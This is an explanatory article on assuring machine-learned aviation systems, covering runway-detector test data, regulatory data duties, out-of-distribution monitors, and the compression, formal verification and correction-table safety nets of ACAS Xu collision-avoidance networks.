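How safe this collection can show a detector to be depends on how many independent trials it provides. The test half contains 53,610 views of runways within the domain. If a detector found all of them and each counted as an independent trial, its miss rate would probably be below about one in 18,000. But the views come from only about 490 runways, and many show the same scene drawn by different programs. If failures depended mainly on the runway, there would be only about 490 independent trials and the limit would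 be about one in 160, though neither figure applies to a real camera.

Another experiment tested detectors at the edge of the domain, using 8,178 views of runways for which the aircraft's position was outside the normal landing limits but within twice those limits. A detector that had never trained on these views as correct answers still found 57% of them. A second detector, which had trained on them, found 95% but scored lower on the strict test, which counted them as false alarms. The network's behavior therefore does not change sharply at the boundary that developers document.

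To compare the two detectors more fairly, the team devised a score that counts whichever of these extra detections give the best result. This is reasonable for research but would be too generous as safety evidence. At an airport with parallel runways, an extra detection might be of the runway next to the one where the aircraft should land.

### Similar duties for cars and under the AI Act

Carmakers have a comparable guide in ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a way to manage the particular risks of AI, such as poor performance in situations missing from the training data. They consider existing standards high-level and propose turning the desired properties of a dataset into measurable limits that engineers can trace back to a safety goal. As in aviation, the developers have to choose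 the limits themselves. The main practical difference is that carmakers can collect mistakes from cars already on the road, label them and retrain, whereas a new landing system has no fleet in service to learn from.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The Act gives no number for "sufficiently". Providers must also look for gaps and biases, and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Aircraft makers will meet the duties mainly through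 aviation rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10.

### What a documented process proves

A complete set of documents can show that the developers considered the right questions and that the data meet the stated requirements. An inspector who compared a list of countries with a list of pictures would notice if developers had trained a system for Britain only on German road signs. After an accident, investigators could also use the documents to find out whether the developers had overlooked a condition or had known about it and accepted the risk.

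The documents cannot show that the requirements were the right ones. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to check completeness against the kinds of variation named in the safety requirements, so the check will not detect a condition that is missing from both the requirements and the data. They also allow a dataset to fall short if the developers explain why. Their example is a young child crossing in front of a fast car, which nobody can safely stage, so the network will have no examples of it even if the explanation is sound.

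Following the process also does not establish a failure rate. Engineers accept careful development as indirect evidence that ordinary software is safe because they have decades of experience with programs built this way, but learned components have no comparable record at the higher assurance levels. Limiting the new standard to level C seems sensible, since a wrong judgement about a level C system should do far less harm than one about a level A system.

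### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add a monitor that warns the crew when a picture looks unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three situations, using the example of a European car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the data do cover. Such a monitor might detect the first two problems but may give no warning of the third, because the picture resembles the training data.

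Even a good monitor has trouble with rare events. Suppose one approach in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor detects 99% of these but also gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary approaches. In a million approaches, it will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If pilots obey every alarm, they will abandon about 10,000 safe landings. The monitor will also miss one unfamiliar approach. If the landing system always fails on unfamiliar approaches, this miss will result in one failure per million landings. On two-hour flights, this rate would be within the limit for major failures but 500 times the limit for catastrophic ones.

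Developers can measure that 99% only on unfamiliar pictures they already have. A monitor tested with fog and snow may still miss smoke from a wildfire. Christensen, Köster and colleagues left learned monitors out of their study because such a monitor also needs training and assurance, and therefore its own domain. Their alternative compares measured conditions, such as speed and altitude, with those in the data. It needs no trained network, but it can detect only changes in conditions that the aircraft measures.

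An alarm also has to come early enough for a response. At the near end of the LARD 2.0 domain, an aircraft on a normal descent is about 31 metres above the runway. At 70 metres per second, it will reach the start of the runway in four seconds. A pilot who has been watching the approach can still climb away. An aircraft with no pilot would need a backup that does not depend on the same camera, either to find the runway or to abandon the landing.

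## Aircraft collision avoidance: a case in which the data can be complete

A handful of numbers describes how two aircraft are approaching each other. Engineers who work on collision avoidance can therefore come much closer to a full list of situations than the developers of a runway detector, who can't list every picture its camera might take. A computer can then calculate the best advice for each situation.

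Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Engineers designed ACAS X, a family of newer systems, to replace it. One version, ACAS Xu, is for uncrewed aircraft and can also tell an aircraft to turn. It flew on a NASA aircraft in 2014.

### A table of 120 million situations

The designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the current situation, the chosen action and chance determine what happens next. A computer gives each action a in each situation s a score:

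Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the immediate penalty, which is large for a near collision and small for an alert. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that situation s′ comes next. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The computer starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards, a method known as dynamic programming.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and one point for an instruction to turn. If the chance of a near collision is 5% without a turn and 1% with one, the scores are −50 and −11, so the best advice is to turn. The computer calculates these scores before the aircraft takes off, so the system only has to look them up in flight.

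*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table for horizontal advice. The table has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The five possible outputs are no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

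The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thinned it by a factor of 180, which left 120 million situations with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. These still take up more than 2 gigabytes, while a table for older aircraft computers must be smaller than about 120 megabytes. Newer computers could hold the table, but certifying aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

### Training a network to copy the table

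Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to reproduce the scores. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size, and its advice differed from the table's in 2.02% of the situations, or about 2.4 million.

In many situations the best two actions have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. Networks trained with ordinary squared error as the loss function matched only 72–74% of the table's turning advice. The team then gave a larger penalty to errors that made the best action look worse or the others look better, and agreement on turns rose to 90–94%.

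The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five kinds of previous advice. Only one runs at a time, so they were slightly faster than the table.

At first these small networks were less safe than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, they had 18.5 near collisions per 100,000, compared with 14.7 for the table. This was partly because the training data didn't match the real system, which adjusts the table's scores in flight, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The networks had learned which advice was best according to the unadjusted scores. After the team corrected this and removed a sharp jump in the scores that the networks had trouble copying, the rate fell to 14.5. The networks still reversed the direction of a turn slightly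 more often than the table did.

### Why the usual limits weaken

The labels here are the table's scores, which come from a calculation. Specialists labeling 120 million situations at one minute each, the rate used in the estimate for eye photographs, would need more than 1,000 working years. Calculating the labels also avoids errors from tired or inconsistent graders.

Engineers can calculate examples of rare situations, such as two fast aircraft meeting at an odd angle, as easily as examples of common ones. The inputs also have known limits, such as an aircraft's top speed, so developers can spread examples over the whole range.

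Even the rule against testing on the training data doesn't apply here in the usual way. Christensen and colleagues studied two simplified versions of ACAS X and used every situation in the table for both training and testing. They describe the task as compressing a known function, so a network that memorises the whole table correctly has done what they wanted.

The table still lists separate points, while real distances and angles vary continuously. A network could give the right advice at 7,000 and 9,000 feet and the wrong advice somewhere in between. Simulating more flights would make it more likely that testers notice such an error, but could not rule out that one exists.

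### Checking a whole region at once

A solver can rule out such errors for some questions. The ACAS Xu networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Engineers call such a unit a ReLU. Take a tiny network with one of them,

y = x − 2 · max(0, x − 1)

and suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 3. If x is at most 1, the unit gives zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is greater than 1, then y = 2 − x, which is less than 1. Two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs.

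Each of the 45 networks has 300 such units, so checking one network could require as many as 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids most of these cases while searching for an input that breaks the required property. The program treats the network as a set of linear equations, adjusts values that violate a limit or a ReLU, and splits the problem into two cases only when repeated adjustments fail. If it rules out every case without finding such an input, the property holds throughout the region.

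One property required that the network not report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is coming almost straight towards the user's own. The property covered cases where the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks they checked, in just under eight hours. They left out three networks for encounters where there had been no previous alert and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least a minute.

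This region makes up about one part in 40 million of the full range of inputs, so only about 25 of a billion random tests would fall in it. The solver covered all of it. However, the two aircraft in this region are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and would meet or pass within about a second. The proof rules out an absurd answer but does not show that the network gives a warning in time.

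For another property, the solver found an input on which one network disagreed with the table, confirming a fault that simulations had already suggested. It ran out of time on a property that covered nearly the whole range of inputs. It also used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its proofs were completely reliable. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) describes a later solver that was up to 5,000 times faster on these properties, and reports that a rounding bug had made Reluplex find violations in two networks that were in fact safe.

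Even with a fast solver, people must still choose which properties to prove. Christensen and colleagues point out that solvers have proved selected properties of these networks, but have not shown that the networks agree with the table everywhere.

### Safety nets

A safety net avoids this problem by using the network only where engineers have shown it to be right. In an earlier design that Christensen and colleagues describe, engineers divided a simplified version of the inputs into 304,000 boxes. Solvers checked whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. If they could not confirm agreement, the system kept the table's entries for that box and used them in flight instead of the network.

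Christensen and colleagues used a simpler check on HCAS and VCAS, open-source prototypes that give horizontal and vertical advice. They ran the networks on every situation in the two tables and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. The situation counts below are calculated from the published table dimensions and agreement rates.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
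| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Situations stored as corrections | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total size of networks and corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table in every listed situation, however poor the network is. A worse network only means a longer list of corrections. This is a stronger safeguard than a monitor that looks for unfamiliar runway pictures, because the developers have already found every mistake on the list and the system doesn't need to recognise new ones in flight.

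The method works only if developers have a trusted answer for every situation they want to cover. The guarantee in the 2026 study also covers only the listed points, and the system rounds anything between them to the nearest point. HCAS lists directions nine degrees apart, so rounding could shift the apparent position of an aircraft 7,000 feet away by about 550 feet. The earlier design with boxes covered the space between points, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

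HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range would require about 1.2 billion situations, compared with the 53,792 that each HCAS network has now. They therefore present their sizes as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified system.

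### Do the simulated flights match the intended mix?

Agreement with the table doesn't measure how often the whole system will prevent a collision. Engineers estimate that by running simulated encounters, and the result again depends on the mix of encounters. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether such data are representative and applies it to 1.97 million rows of HCAS and VCAS simulations.

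They begin by dividing the range of each input into bins, usually 100, and require at least one example in every bin. If the data pass, they compare the share of examples in each bin with a target share. Let P_i be the target share for bin i and Q_i the share in the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = Σ P_i · ln(P_i / Q_i)

and Cramér's V, in the form they use, is

V = √( Σ (Q_i − P_i)² / P_i )

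The KL divergence and V are both zero when the shares match exactly. The KL divergence rises steeply when the data contain very few examples of something that should be common, while V measures the overall size of the differences.

Suppose that other aircraft should appear equally often ahead, to the right, behind and to the left, but that 1,000 simulated encounters contain 400, 300, 200 and 100 of these. Every bin has examples, so the data pass the first stage. The KL divergence is

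0.25 · (ln 0.625 + ln 0.833 + ln 1.25 + ln 2.5) ≈ 0.12

and Cramér's V is

√( (0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15²) / 0.25 ) ≈ 0.45

Stefani and colleagues suggest that a KL divergence below 0.15 and a V below 0.20 are good. They require both, so these data would fail. The thresholds are their own guidance, since EASA sets none.

They had also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution. Its statistic is n·V², where n is the number of examples, so with enough data the test rejects the fit even when the difference is tiny. It rejected the VCAS data on the time to closest approach, for which V was only 0.0013.

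Four of the eight inputs passed both stages. The other four had empty bins. For the relative altitude of the two aircraft, for example, the data filled about 90% of the bins but lay mostly within 500 feet of zero, while the target was much more spread out. The mismatch may be partly due to the target, which Stefani and colleagues chose by expert judgement instead of measuring real traffic. They suggest replacing such assumptions with data from air traffic surveillance. One example per bin is also a very low minimum, and they want future versions to require enough examples to estimate each bin's share reliably.

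The test considers one input at a time and leaves completeness to separate work, which is a serious gap. For example, half of the other aircraft in the data could be ahead and half behind, and half could be flying towards the user's aircraft and half away. Both inputs could match their targets exactly even if every aircraft ahead was flying away, in which case the simulations would contain no head-on encounters.

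### Errors in the model behind the table

If the table's advice is wrong for real aircraft, neither a solver nor a safety net will reveal it. The advice depends on assumptions about how pilots respond, how accurate the sensors are and how other aircraft move. With a complete table, the place to look for a mismatch with reality is therefore the model that produced the training data, rather than the data themselves. The same is true when researchers use a physics-based model to generate storms.

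Suppose the model is designed for pilots who respond within five seconds, and a real pilot takes ten. If two aircraft are closing at 2,000 feet per second, they will be 10,000 feet closer than the model allows for when the pilot acts. A network could reproduce the table perfectly and still warn this pilot too late. In the operating plan that Christensen and colleagues adopted, the pilot must also check that the advice is safe to follow, which takes time.

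Sensor errors create a similar problem. ACAS Xu considers several possible situations instead of relying on a single measured position, gives each a weight, and chooses the action with the best weighted score. If the real errors are larger than the designers assumed, the weights will be wrong. The plan for HCAS and VCAS also assumes that every other aircraft broadcasts its position. If one does not, the right advice may be in the table, but the system lacks the measurements to look it up.

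The behaviour of other aircraft is uncertain too. A model based on airliners, which mostly fly straight, may give poor advice near a drone that turns sharply. Engineers can compare the model with records of ordinary flights, but those records contain few near collisions, so data on rare events are scarce here too.

Even if all the assumptions are right, the table doesn't prevent every near collision. In tests by Julian and colleagues, it had 14.7 near collisions per 100,000 simulated encounters, and a perfect copy would have the same rate. To convert this to a rate per flight hour, engineers would need to know how often such encounters happen.

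### Similar tasks, and why camera images differ

The same approach suits other tasks in which a network replaces a slow but trusted calculation that has only a few bounded inputs. An engine controller might choose the amount of fuel from the engine's speed, load and temperature. A battery controller might set a charging limit from voltage, current and temperature. Chess endings with very few pieces are another example, because a computer can work out the correct result of every position. For the two controllers, engineers would still have to check that the calculation describes the real engine or battery.

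Camera images have far too many inputs. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has five, while even the small pictures of handwritten digits that researchers often use to test solvers have 784 pixels. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* tested its solver on such digits, but checked properties for 50 randomly chosen pictures at a time. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which developers often use for images.

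Even with better solvers, image recognition would still lack a definition of a correct answer. An engineer can describe a head-on encounter by setting limits on five numbers, but there is no similar description of a runway in pixel values, and no trusted calculation can label every picture a camera might produce.

A single aircraft system can contain both kinds of task. In the landing system, engineers can thoroughly check the geometry of the last stage, but not the networks that locate the runway's corners for that stage. Similarly, if a drone had to use a camera to find other aircraft, its table of advice could be complete even though the network that supplied their distance and direction had the usual gaps in its training data.
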